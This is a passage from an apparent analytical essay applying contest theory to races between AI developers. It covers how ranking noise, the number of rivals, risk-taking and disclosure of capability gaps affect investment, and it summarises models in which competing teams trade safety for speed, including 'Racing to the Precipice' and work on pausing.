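r·p₁·p₂·V,

with p₁ and p₂ the two chances of winning. Raising the decisiveness r increases the first term, but it also helps the stronger developer, which makes the race more lopsided and shrinks p₁·p₂. Suppose developer 2 needs five times as much money to achieve the same effect. At r = 0.25, developer 1 wins 60% of the time and each developer spends 6% of the prize. Spending peaks at about 14% when r is 0.96 and developer 1 wins 82% of the time. If developer 2 needs ten times as much money, the peak comes at r = 0.67, which means a noisier contest.

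Zhewei Wang's *The optimal accuracy level in asymmetric contests* (2010) extends the analysis to contests so decisive that the competitors randomise their effort. According to Drugov and Ryvkin's summary, total effort is highest at an intermediate level of noise, and that level rises as the competitors become more unequal.

The value of an extra unit of investment may also depend on how good the developer already is. In the running example, one unit adds the same capability for both developers, but a laboratory with better researchers might get more out of each additional chip. Bastani and colleagues model this by multiplying investment by skill, where skill is normally distributed. In their example, two competitors who both have an average skill of 0.5 invest 0.38 each. If one competitor's average skill rises to 1.5, both invest 0.47, although the contest has become less equal, because ties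 now tend to occur at higher levels of skill, where investment achieves more. They warn that investment cannot keep rising as the gap widens, because a competitor that falls too far behind will prefer to invest nothing.

### More than two developers

A developer with several rivals has to beat the luckiest of them. *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2019) shows that investment then depends on how likely a developer is to match that rival's luck. The table applies the paper's formula to the running example, with equal developers and s = 1 between any two.

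| Developers | Investment by each | Total investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.18 |

Beyond three developers, each one invests less as rivals join, but total investment keeps growing. This pattern depends on how luck is distributed. If luck is spread evenly over a range, the number of rivals doesn't affect how much each developer invests. If luck has a heavy tail, so that enormous strokes of luck occasionally occur, more rivals can reduce even total investment. Ryvkin and Drugov mention that such luck is common in sales of creative and innovative products. If AI breakthroughs are similar, adding developers to a race that already has many could lower total investment.

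Three or more unequal developers usually invest different amounts even if their costs are the same. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to each developer having a different strongest opponent. Two laboratories near the front mainly have to beat each other, while a third that is far behind has to beat both.

The number of developers can depend on the noise. Suppose a developer joins the race only if it expects a payoff of at least 0.15, which it could earn elsewhere. With s = 0.5, two developers enter and invest 0.80 each, for a total of 1.60. A third would reduce everyone's payoff to about 0.015, so it stays out. With s = 1, each developer invests less, so four enter. They invest about 0.36 each, for a total of 1.46. Doubling the noise therefore reduces total investment by only 9%, whereas it would have halved it if the number of developers had stayed at two.

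Drugov and Ryvkin prove more generally that more noise attracts at least as many entrants and tends to lower what each of them invests, with exceptions because the number of entrants must be a whole number. They also cite a finding by Fu, Jiao and Lu (2015) that a more decisive ratio contest can drive competitors away. Total effort is therefore highest at an intermediate level of decisiveness.

### When a laggard can choose a riskier project

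In Lazear and Rosen's model, competitors choose how much to invest but not how risky their work is, whereas real developers choose both. *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments* (2025) gives the example of a chief executive who decides how hard to work and whether the firm's research will be innovative or conservative. Similarly, an AI laboratory might improve a proven training method or try an untested one.

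A developer that is behind has good reason to take risks. In the running example with h = 1 and s = 0.5, the laggard wins 2% of the time. Suppose it can switch to a project with the same average result but enough extra uncertainty to raise s to 1, and the leader sees the switch before either invests. The laggard's chance of winning rises to 16%, and both developers increase their investment from 0.11 to 0.24. The laggard would switch even if the risky project were worse on average by 0.5. It would then win about 7% of the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.06 instead of 0.02. The laggard may therefore be able to reopen a race that looks decided by choosing a riskier project.

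The leader would like to remove that noise and may be able to do so by copying its rival. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, studies two firms with fixed research budgets that repeatedly choose between two research paths. If they take the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them does not change, whereas their results are independent if they take different paths. In the running example's terms, taking the same path increases the covariance between the two results and so reduces s. A leader that is far enough ahead has less to gain from extending its lead than to lose from being caught, so it wants to take the same path as the laggard, while the laggard wants to take a different one.

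If the two paths are equally promising, each firm chooses between them at random with equal probability, so that its rival cannot predict the choice. If one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The laggard accepts a worse chance of success in order to be different, and on average it falls further behind. Cabral finds that if one path is much better, both firms take it. The result also depends on having only two firms. Cabral compares this to sailing, where the leader in a two-boat race can copy the other boat's moves but has no equally easy strategy against a fleet.

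Firms can also control risk without choosing the same projects. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two competitors who can both influence how much the gap between them fluctuates, but not its average direction. Patient competitors play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a simple condition, both also take risks while the race is close, and one soon becomes dominant.

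## Theory: when developers choose one investment and when they randomise

The results so far for equal developers assume that the ranking is noisy enough for each developer to choose a single level of investment. If the ranking is accurate enough, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

### The race without noise

Suppose two equal developers compete in an all-pay auction for a prize worth V. If both invest but one invests more, the other loses its investment and would do better to invest nothing. The winner would then do better to cut its own investment to almost nothing. If they tie below V, either can raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty by investing one dollar more. If they tie at V, each expects to lose V/2 and would do better to stay out. So there is no equilibrium in which each developer chooses a single investment with certainty.

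To find the mixed equilibrium, let F(x) be the probability that the rival invests less than x. A developer that invests x expects V·F(x) − x. It is willing to choose at random among several amounts only if they are all equally profitable, so this expression must be the same for every amount it might choose. The lowest of those amounts is zero, which almost never wins and earns nothing. Every other amount must therefore also earn nothing on average, which gives

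F(x) = x/V.

Each developer picks its investment uniformly at random between 0 and V, the value of the prize. With V = 1, a developer that invests 0.3 wins 30% of the time and one that invests 0.8 wins 80% of the time, so expected winnings equal the investment and expected profit is zero. Each developer spends V/2 on average, so together they spend V on average, the full value of the prize.

Developers spend less in total when they are unequal. Suppose the prize is worth 2 to developer 1 and 1 to developer 2. Developer 1 still invests uniformly between 0 and 1. Developer 2 invests nothing half the time and otherwise also invests uniformly between 0 and 1. Their average combined investment falls from 1 to 0.75, and developer 1 expects a profit of 1, the difference between the two valuations. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, describes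 this decline as a known result but warns that it depends on the competitors knowing each other's strength.

### Ratio contests

Noise can restore a pure equilibrium. In the ratio contest with two equal developers, a little more investment raises the chance of winning at the rate r/(4x) when both invest x. Setting the benefit, rV/(4x), equal to the cost of one dollar per dollar gives

x = rV/4.

Each developer wins half the time, so its expected profit is V/2 − rV/4. This is positive when r is below 2 and zero when r equals 2. At r = 3, each developer would spend 0.75V under the formula for a 50% chance of winning V, so it would do better to stay out. But if one stays out, the other can win by spending very little, which gives the first a reason to compete again. Equal developers therefore randomise their investments when r is above 2.

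When r = 2, a developer that outspends its rival two to one wins 80% of the time. The win rate that marks the boundary for a pure equilibrium hardly depends on the shape of the noise. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2018) studies two equal competitors whose results are their effort multiplied by luck. It proves that a pure equilibrium exists exactly when there is enough noise to leave both with a non-negative profit. If luck follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale and each unit of effort costs the same, the boundary is where a competitor that spends twice as much as its rival wins 81% of the time.

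This gives a rough test for AI. Suppose the prize goes to whichever of two models wins a majority of 10,000 user votes. A 3-point lead on LM Arena's scale then wins about 80% of the time. If doubling its budget would gain a developer more than 3 points, and voting is the only source of noise, equal developers have no pure equilibrium. If instead each voter gives their business to the model they prefer, a developer needs a 241-point lead to win 80% of them, and a pure equilibrium is much easier to sustain. Luck in training adds noise in both cases, so the real threshold for the majority vote is higher than 3 points.

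Three things move the boundary:

- **More rivals.** With n equal developers, the pure equilibrium survives only while r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three developers and 1.33 for four. Each wins less often, so its profit runs out sooner.
- **Unequal costs.** The weaker developer's profit runs out first. If it needs twice as much money for the same effect, the limit for two developers falls from 2 to about 1.38. If it needs five times as much, the limit is about 1.16.
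- **Rising costs.** If the cost of investing x is proportional to x² instead of x, the limit for two equal developers doubles to 4, because spending stops growing earlier.

Once equal developers in the ratio contest start to randomise, further precision does not change their average spending. Each spends V/2 for certain at r = 2, and still spends V/2 on average when there is no noise. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2015) generalises this result. Earlier work had looked at one particular equilibrium, which left open whether others behaved differently. The paper gives simple conditions under which every equilibrium of a contest with a little noise has the same expected profits and total spending as the all-pay auction. An analyst estimating expected spending in such contests can therefore ignore the remaining noise.

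### Difference-form contests with constant costs

If every unit of investment costs 1 in the difference form, an extra unit is still worth at most V·g(0), its value in a tie. When V is at most 1/g(0), no extra unit is worth more than it costs, so nobody invests. Hirshleifer used logistic noise, with G(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)), where η measures decisiveness and the standard deviation is about 1.81/η. Its density at zero is η/4, so nobody invests if V is at most 4/η.

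Above that level, equal developers cannot both stay at zero, but they have no other stable pair of investments either. Let V = 1 and η = 5, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Suppose each developer in turn makes its best response to the other's latest choice:

1. If developer 2 invests nothing, developer 1 does best with 0.19, which wins 72% of the time.
2. Developer 2 then leapfrogs to 0.38 and becomes the one that wins 72% of the time.
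3. Developer 1 goes to 0.58.
4. Overtaking again would cost developer 2 about 0.77 for a 72% chance, so it drops back to zero.
5. Developer 1 no longer needs 0.58 and returns to 0.19.

The cycle then repeats. Raman and colleagues prove with the same leapfrogging step that two AI developers have no pure equilibrium under these conditions.

In the mixed equilibrium of this example, each developer invests nothing 40% of the time and 0.355 the other 60%. When the rival invests 0.355, matching it raises the chance of winning from 14% to 50%, a gain worth almost exactly the 0.355 it costs. The expected profit is 0.29, so equal developers can randomise while the race is still profitable. In the ratio contest, randomising begins only when profit reaches zero.

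The example is typical in that the developers choose among only a few amounts. Ewerhart proves that for logistic, normal and similar noise, the equilibrium is unique and each side chooses among a finite number of investments. The two sides' numbers of options differ by at most one, and the weaker side's options always include zero. As the noise vanishes, profits approach those of the all-pay auction. *The Power of Passivity* restates a bound on how quickly this happens. With two developers and logistic noise, at least one has an expected profit of no more than 2/η.

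### When one developer gets more for its money

Hirshleifer and, later, Kyung Hwan Baik looked only at pure equilibria and found none in which both sides invest. Ewerhart adds the mixed equilibria. He writes about war, so he calls the four possible outcomes peace, submission, insurgency and war. In the next example, η is still 5 and the prize is still worth 1 to developer 2, but it is worth more to developer 1, for instance because developer 1 converts money into capability more cheaply.

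| Value of the prize to developer 1 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 to about 1.4 | Both randomise ("war") |
| About 1.4 to 2.1 | Developer 1 invests 0.42; developer 2 randomises ("insurgency") |
| Above 2.1 | Developer 1 invests a definite amount; developer 2 invests nothing ("submission") |

When developer 1's value is 1.5, developer 2 invests nothing 64% of the time and 0.62 otherwise. Developer 1 wins 67% of the time overall, but only 28% of the time when developer 2 invests. If developer 1 is a stronger leader, with a value of 2, developer 2 invests only 4% of the time instead of 36%, but the amount it invests is still 0.62.

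The pattern depends on the shape of the noise. Che and Gale (2000) assumed uniform noise, so that every error within a fixed range is equally likely. Ewerhart shows that the middle row of the table then applies only when the weaker side values the prize at one exact amount. With uniform noise, the weaker side also never gives up completely if its valuation is above 1/g(0), whereas with logistic noise a strong enough leader can make it do so.

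With more than two developers, Ewerhart and Sun (2020), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that high and intermediate noise produce a pure equilibrium in which at most one competitor invests. With little noise, some competitors randomise and others may not. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) adds that each competitor's highest possible investment is then either close to the second-highest valuation of the prize or exactly zero. This split can occur even among identical competitors, so two of four equally good laboratories might compete fiercely while the other two stay out. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the two absent laboratories were weaker.

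### The running example and rising costs

In the running example, costs start near zero and rise, so developers still invest a little when noise is high. With s = 1, each developer invests 0.40, but if every unit cost 1, neither would invest anything.

Rising costs also stop the developers from raising their investments indefinitely, because another unit eventually costs more than it is worth. In the difference form, the benefit of another unit depends only on the gap between the developers, so it stays the same if both invest 0.1 more. If costs were constant, two developers that wanted to invest more before that increase would still want to afterwards, until one of them gave up.

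Drugov and Ryvkin note that this protection holds only if costs rise fast enough relative to the height and steepness of the noise density. In the running example, when s is at least 0.49, each further unit of investment adds less to a developer's expected payoff than the one before, whatever the rival does, so a pure equilibrium must exist. Between equal developers, there is still a pure equilibrium until s falls to about 0.40. At that point each invests 0.99 and expects a profit of less than 1% of the prize, and a developer would do just as well by investing only about 0.07. With any less noise it would prefer the small investment, so the equilibrium no longer exists.

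A head start changes the boundary. The only possible pure equilibrium is still for both developers to invest g(h), so it is enough to check whether either could do better by investing a different amount.

| Developer 1's lead, h | Smallest s with a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | any positive s |

A moderate lead makes it harder for developers to settle on one investment each. With a lead of h = 0.5 and s just below 0.49, each extra unit of investment brings the laggard closer to a tie, so the value of the next unit rises, and it rises faster than the cost. The laggard would therefore rather invest more or less than the leader than invest the same amount. With a lead of 1.5, closing the gap would cost 1.125, which is more than the prize, so the laggard invests very little and the leader can invest little too.

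### A guarantee for AI developers

The most direct result for AI is Theorem 1 of Raman and colleagues, which gives a condition for a pure equilibrium with any number of developers and categories. Returns to investment must diminish quickly enough to outweigh the curvature of the formula for winning.

Suppose that investing x raises capability by a·log(1 + x), that each unit costs the same and that the noise is logistic. The condition then simplifies to

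1/η ≥ a.

The scale of the noise is 1/η, so the condition requires a standard deviation of at least 1.81a. The condition does not depend on the size of the prize. If a single vote awards the prize, the condition holds as long as doubling 1 + x adds no more than 120 points on LM Arena's scale. For a large budget, doubling 1 + x is nearly the same as doubling the budget.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With logarithmic returns, the chance of winning becomes a ratio contest in 1 + x, with r = aη, so the guarantee covers r up to 1. If two equal developers compete for a prize worth 40 units of money, at r = 1 each invests 9 and expects a profit of 11, so competition could become much fiercer before investing stopped being worthwhile. The pure equilibrium lasts until r is about 2.09, which means it needs less than half the noise that the theorem requires.

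A bigger limitation is that the developers in this model maximise their average win rate. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of objective affects whether an equilibrium exists. If the prize goes to the top-ranked model instead, there can be far less noise, and the theorem is then little help in predicting whether budgets will be stable. The theorem also does not cover developers that can raise their scores without raising capability, which can remove a pure equilibrium for a separate reason.

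Whether developers randomise also depends on how one developer's spending changes the effectiveness of another's. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, study a contest in which the leader's spending can make the laggard's next dollar either more or less effective. They give research races as an example. Strong patents hold the laggard back, while imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change employers help it. In their model, equal rivals randomise only if the leader's spending holds the laggard back strongly enough. If AI methods spread quickly between laboratories, budgets may be steadier than the ratio contest predicts, because in that contest the leader's spending always hurts the laggard.

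### Where total investment peaks

For equal developers at moderate noise, a more accurate ranking raises investment, but only up to a point. In Morgan and colleagues' model, total output is highest at the smallest amount of noise that still allows a pure equilibrium in which everyone takes part. If costs rise with output, making the ranking any more accurate than this reduces the total.

At the peak, competition has already reduced expected profit to zero, so developers cannot afford to spend more on average. Greater precision only makes their spending uneven, which is wasteful when each extra unit of capability costs more than the last. In the running example, spending 0.5 for certain buys 1 unit of capability. Spending 0 or 1 with equal probability costs the same on average but buys an average of only 0.71 units. If every unit costs the same, uneven spending wastes nothing, and every noise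 level below the boundary gives the same total.

Morgan and colleagues extend the result to ratio contests with any number of equal competitors. The table applies their result to the running example's prize and costs and compares the peak with a noiseless race in which all developers follow the same mixed strategy.

| Developers | Total investment at the peak | Total without noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
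| 2 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 13% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.26 | 20% |
| 10 | 4.47 | 2.57 | 43% |

With two developers, a perfectly accurate benchmark would reduce total investment only slightly below its peak. The reduction is much larger with many developers, because most of them invest very little most of the time. In the running example's difference-form contest, the drop for two developers is similarly small, from 1.98 just before the pure equilibrium disappears to 1.89 with no noise.

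Morgan and colleagues also model a large population of competitors who differ in ability. Greater precision drives out the weakest first. Their exit reduces output only slightly, and those who remain may work harder, so perfect accuracy can be best when the differences are moderate. When the differences are very large, the strongest competitors become complacent because they no longer need a safety margin against bad luck, and some noise again raises total output.

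### What randomising could mean for a laboratory

An obvious objection to mixed strategies is that firms do not choose their investments at random. Boards approve budgets after months of analysis. Raman and colleagues concentrate on pure equilibria partly because these do not require developers to randomise. Mixed strategies also have a theoretical problem, which is that every option in the mix is equally profitable, so a developer has no incentive to choose among them with the probabilities the equilibrium requires.

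One answer is that the probabilities describe what rivals can predict, not how the laboratory decides. In the earlier example where the leader values the prize at 1.5, the laggard's investment works because the leader cannot predict it. If the leader knew the laggard was about to invest 0.62, it would raise its own investment from 0.42 to 0.95, and the laggard's chance of winning would fall from 72% to 16%. If it knew the laggard was staying out, it would save money by investing only 0.33. The laggard therefore has a reason to hide its plans from the leader, which would benefit from knowing them.

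The game theorist John Harsanyi developed the idea that private information can make a reasoned decision look random from outside. Suppose two laboratories compete without noise, and each privately learns a number t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that slightly raises the value of the prize to it, from 1 to 1 + 0.1t. For example, t might reflect how promising an unpublished result looks. In equilibrium, each laboratory invests t + 0.05t², which it strictly prefers to any other amount, so neither randomises. But a rival that cannot see t faces an investment spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.05, nearly the same as in the mixed equilibrium.

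A mixed strategy can also describe how a population divides between choices. Morgan and colleagues show that, with very many identical competitors, total output is the same whether each takes part with a probability of 60% or 60% of them take part for certain and the rest stay out. This could fit many start-ups deciding whether to train their own models, but it fits a race between three or four large laboratories less well.

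Ewerhart considers another route to the mixed equilibrium, in which competitors learn by keeping a record of what the other side has done and choosing the best response to it each time. Each choice is deterministic, but over many rounds the frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. Frontier laboratories may never get enough rounds for this to happen, because they train few generations of models, and chips, costs and the prize change between generations.

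The secrecy argument also applies better to decisions that rivals cannot easily observe. Rivals can often see a large data centre being built, so its owner cannot count on surprise. They find it harder to see how a laboratory divides its computing power between projects, or whether it has committed most of it to one training run. Randomised behaviour is therefore more plausible in those internal choices than in the total budget. A single observed choice cannot confirm that a developer is randomising, because a developer with a fixed plan could have made the same choice. Experiments are needed to test whether people randomise as the theory predicts.

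## Theory: not knowing who is ahead

The calculations so far assume that both developers know the true gap between them, but in practice they have to estimate it. To isolate the effect of not knowing the gap, we keep the ranking noise in the running example at s = 1. Let the gap h follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so either developer may be ahead and gaps larger than 2 are rare.

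### A public signal of the gap

If neither developer knows the gap h, each judges the value of an extra unit of investment by how likely the race is to be close, averaged over all possible gaps. The unknown gap acts as additional noise. The sum of h and the error in the scores has a standard deviation of √2, so each developer invests 0.399/√2, or about 0.28.

Suppose an evaluator whom both developers trust announces the exact gap before they choose. Each then invests g(h), as it would at any known gap. The table also includes a noisy announcement whose error has a standard deviation of 1.

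| Best estimate of the gap | No signal | Noisy public signal | Perfect public signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 2 | – | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Average investment | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average cost to each | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.046 |

The announcement makes developers invest more in close races and less in lopsided ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the running example, each developer's investment equals the density of a near-tie given what it knows. Averaging that density over all the announcements the evaluator might make gives 0.28, the same as with no announcement, however precise the signal is.

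The average cost does rise, because uneven investment costs more than steady investment with the same average. A perfect signal raises it by about 15% and a noisy one by 3%. Both developers see the same announcement and still invest equal amounts, so neither becomes more likely to win. Before the announcement, both would prefer that the evaluator said nothing. *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, which models a progress report during a contest, likewise finds that a policy of releasing information always lowers the competitors' expected payoffs.

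The extra cost depends on the ranking noise, s. With s = 0.5, a perfect signal raises the average cost by 67%, because an accurate ranking makes investment depend heavily on the gap. With s = 2, the increase is only 2%.

In this example, announcing who is ahead without the size of the lead does not change how much either developer invests. The race is as likely to be close when developer 1 leads as when developer 2 does, so both still invest 0.28. A leaderboard that showed only the developers' ranking would therefore affect their investment less than one that also showed their scores.

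### When disclosure changes average investment

The exact balance depends on the shape of the cost curve. *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) studies a two-stage contest won by the competitor with the higher combined score. An organiser decides before the contest how much to reveal about the score gap it will see after the first stage. That gap corresponds to h in the running example.

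Aoyagi proves three results for equal competitors and enough noise to allow a pure equilibrium:

- If marginal cost rises in a straight line, as in the running example, average investment is the same under every disclosure policy.
- If marginal cost rises faster and faster, revealing nothing gives the highest average investment.
- If marginal cost rises more and more slowly, revealing everything does.

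In the second case, further investment soon becomes too expensive for a developer in a close race, so investment rises less in close races than it falls in lopsided ones. For example, if the cost is x³/3, announcing the exact gap lowers average investment from 0.53 to 0.52. If the cost is instead proportional to x to the power 1.5, scaled so that marginal cost is √x, the announcement raises average investment from 0.080 to 0.092.

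The second case probably fits AI better. If capability rises with the logarithm of spending, each further unit of capability multiplies the total cost, so marginal cost rises at an increasing rate. As long as the prize is large enough to keep both developers spending, disclosure then leaves their average spending unchanged but makes it less even, which lowers the average capability it buys.

Disclosure does not change first-stage investment in Aoyagi's symmetric equilibrium. A competitor might want to invest early to influence what its rival will hear about the gap, but any announcement that strengthens this motive for one competitor weakens it equally for the other, so equal competitors ignore the motive.

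These results assume that the value of extra investment does not depend on a developer's skill. Ederer's *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* finds that when skill makes effort more productive, competitors also learn from feedback how productive they are, which can motivate them. They may also work harder before receiving feedback in order to look skilled. A laboratory that learns it has an unusually good research team may therefore increase its budget even if it also learns that the race is not close.

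### Private signals

Developers rarely have the same information, since each knows its own unreleased models better than its rival does. When signals are private, the two developers no longer invest the same amount, so average investment with information no longer equals average investment without it. Their unequal investments then change the gap between them, and therefore how often the race is close. Aoyagi names this asymmetry as the main difficulty in extending the model to private feedback.

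Suppose developer 1 learns h exactly and developer 2 learns nothing. Developer 2 always invests 0.28. When developer 1 leads by 2, it invests 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 it would invest if both knew the gap, because developer 2 does not realise how far behind it is and keeps investing. When developer 1 trails by 2, it invests only 0.03. Each developer's average investment falls from 0.282 to 0.281, so in this example the equality fails by less than half a percent. The larger effect is that developer 2 wastes money on races it has almost certainly lost or won.

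### Adding safety

Learning who is ahead may barely change developers' average investment, but it can greatly change the risk of an accident. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. The team chooses a safety level q between 0 and 1, and its score is c − q. The team with the highest score always wins, and its system works safely with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster.

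A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not care who wins. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than what a team can gain by cutting safety.

The authors compare three information conditions. With two teams, they work as follows.

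**No information.** Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Suppose both choose safety level q. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth qe, so the expected gain is εqe/μ. The expected loss is ε/2, because the team wins half the time and its risk of disaster is then higher by ε. The gain and loss are equal at q = μ/(2e), so both teams choose that level, or full safety if μ/(2e) exceeds 1.

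With **private information**, each team knows only its own capability c and chooses safety level q = c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. A weak team expects to be behind and cuts safety to compensate, while a strong team can be careful.

With **public information**, both teams know both capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety q, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing less than q − Δ. Overtaking is worth about q − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)q. The leader therefore chooses the safety level at which these two values are equal, q = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

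The table applies the authors' formulas to two teams.

| Enmity, e | Capability range, μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. In most rows, this is because safety cannot exceed 1. Teams without information already choose full safety, so learning that the gap is wide cannot make them more careful, while learning that it is narrow makes them less careful. The investment model had no such ceiling, so the two effects could cancel.

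The comparison between private and public information is less clear. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls with the square of μ. Under public information, the winner takes risks whenever the teams are close, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to μ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when μ is large. At e = 0.5, it becomes the more dangerous of the two once μ exceeds about 1.67. For any μ of at least 1 + e, the condition is

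μ > [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e).

More teams usually increase the danger. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the disaster risk from 0% to 60% without information, from 56% to 72% with private information, and from 42% to 67% with public information. But when μ is large, adding teams under private information lowers the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win. At μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

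"Racing to the Precipice" presents the result as an information hazard, a case where people are better off not knowing something. This is of limited use as advice for AI developers, since a laboratory cannot be made to forget its own capability. The paper replies that researchers may know their resources but not how hard advanced AI is to build, and so not know their real chances. That was more plausible in 2013 than it is for companies that now test their models constantly. For these companies, the useful comparison is between knowing only their own capability (private information) and also knowing their rivals' (public information).

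The danger also depends on how much the loser suffers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge by developers to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If they pledge half and value the donations as much as their own profits, effective enmity falls by half. At e = 1 and μ = 1, this lowers the disaster risk under public information from 67% to 42%. Developers usually still want to join such an agreement after learning each other's capabilities.

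### Disclosure when the ranking is noisy

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add noise to the ranking in Armstrong's model, using the same logistic formula as Hirshleifer. Two states choose safety levels as before. The paper uses m for decisiveness instead of η, which it uses for enmity. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

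In the model, disclosure has two opposing effects. Some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut safety to win. With η = 0.9 and m = 6, the disaster risk is 63% if both states know they are level, 46% if they know the gap is 0.5 and 10% if they know it is 1. When the gap is 1, the leader chooses full safety, and almost all the risk comes from the 15% chance that the laggard wins.

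Which effect dominates depends on decisiveness. The table shows the model's results for η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the values in the paper's main illustration, averaged over all possible gaps. The second column gives a state's chance of winning if it sacrifices a tenth of full safety in an otherwise level race.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance after a cut of 0.1 | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
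| 3 | 57% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 6 | 65% | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 12 | 77% | 13% | 48% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Disclosing capabilities reduces the risk when m is below about 6 and increases it when m is higher. For these values of enmity and μ, the difference disappears again as m grows without limit. In the model, states with no information are provably never more dangerous than states that know only their own capability, whatever the decisiveness.

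Danger responds more strongly to decisiveness under public information because most of it comes from close races. When two states know they are level, each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), so halving the decisiveness m doubles their safety, up to a maximum of 1. Under private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that expect to be behind. They have reason to take risks even when the ranking is fairly noisy, so extra noise makes them safer only gradually.

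For AI, the effect of publishing capabilities therefore depends on how publication changes the prize. If evaluators privately give each developer an accurate estimate of the gap, while customers still choose by rough rankings, developers have more information but the contest is no more decisive. At low decisiveness, this lowers the risk. A precise public benchmark that customers also follow gives developers information but also raises m, the decisiveness of the contest. In the table, moving from private information at m = 3 to public information at m = 12 raises the risk from 28% to 53%.

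These results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states test dangerous systems, each bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but receives only part of the benefit, so both become less careful. Without information and with no limit on decisiveness, the risk rises from 20% to 56% if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's. This case may be closer to AI development, where several companies build and release powerful models at about the same time.

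The model also holds the budget fixed, so a state can only choose how to divide it between speed and safety. In practice, a developer that learns it is far behind might spend less on everything, including safety.

### Uncertainty and the decision to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives its two countries a coarser choice, to race or to pause. Racing gives a country an advantage over a rival that pauses, but a win by a racing country carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Greater technological uncertainty, σ, gives the weaker side a better chance of winning.

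The paper finds that more uncertainty makes a mutual pause stable under a wider range of conditions. In an example with two equally capable countries, the loser gains nothing if the other wins safely. At σ = 0.1, a country that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, so it prefers to pause too only if C is above 1.6. At σ = 0.2, it wins 68% of the time, and this threshold falls to about 0.8. The threshold for pausing while the rival races falls from 8.9 to 2.2. At either level of σ, if C is between the two thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so each country's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause.

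This result is about ranking noise, because in the authors' formulas one of the two countries always wins and σ only affects which one, although they describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Both countries know the capability gap. The authors leave uncertainty about the gap to future work, and conjecture from Armstrong's results that this uncertainty would also make a pause more stable.

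Their formulas support the conjecture in at least one simple case. Suppose σ = 0.1 and one country is ahead by 0.2. If both know which is ahead, the laggard wins 12% of the time under a mutual pause but 38% if it alone races, so it pauses only if C is above about 3.6. If neither knows, and each thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, each is willing to pause once C is above about 0.7. Ignorance helps because the laggard has the most to gain from breaking the pause, and neither country knows that it is the laggard.

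But not knowing who is ahead can also make restraint harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh note that the Armstrong model is static, so developers cannot observe and respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models developers who can. In that model, hidden progress lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so the firm is more tempted to break a mutual slowdown. Secrecy may therefore make developers more careful in a single decision but make a lasting agreement less stable.

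### Would an ignorant developer assume the worst?

A common objection to the case for ignorance is that a developer that doesn't know its rival's progress will assume the rival is ahead and race harder. A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history of spying on the Manhattan Project posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that without information, the conservative assumption is that the other side is at least as far along, so a developer should spend as little on safety as it can.

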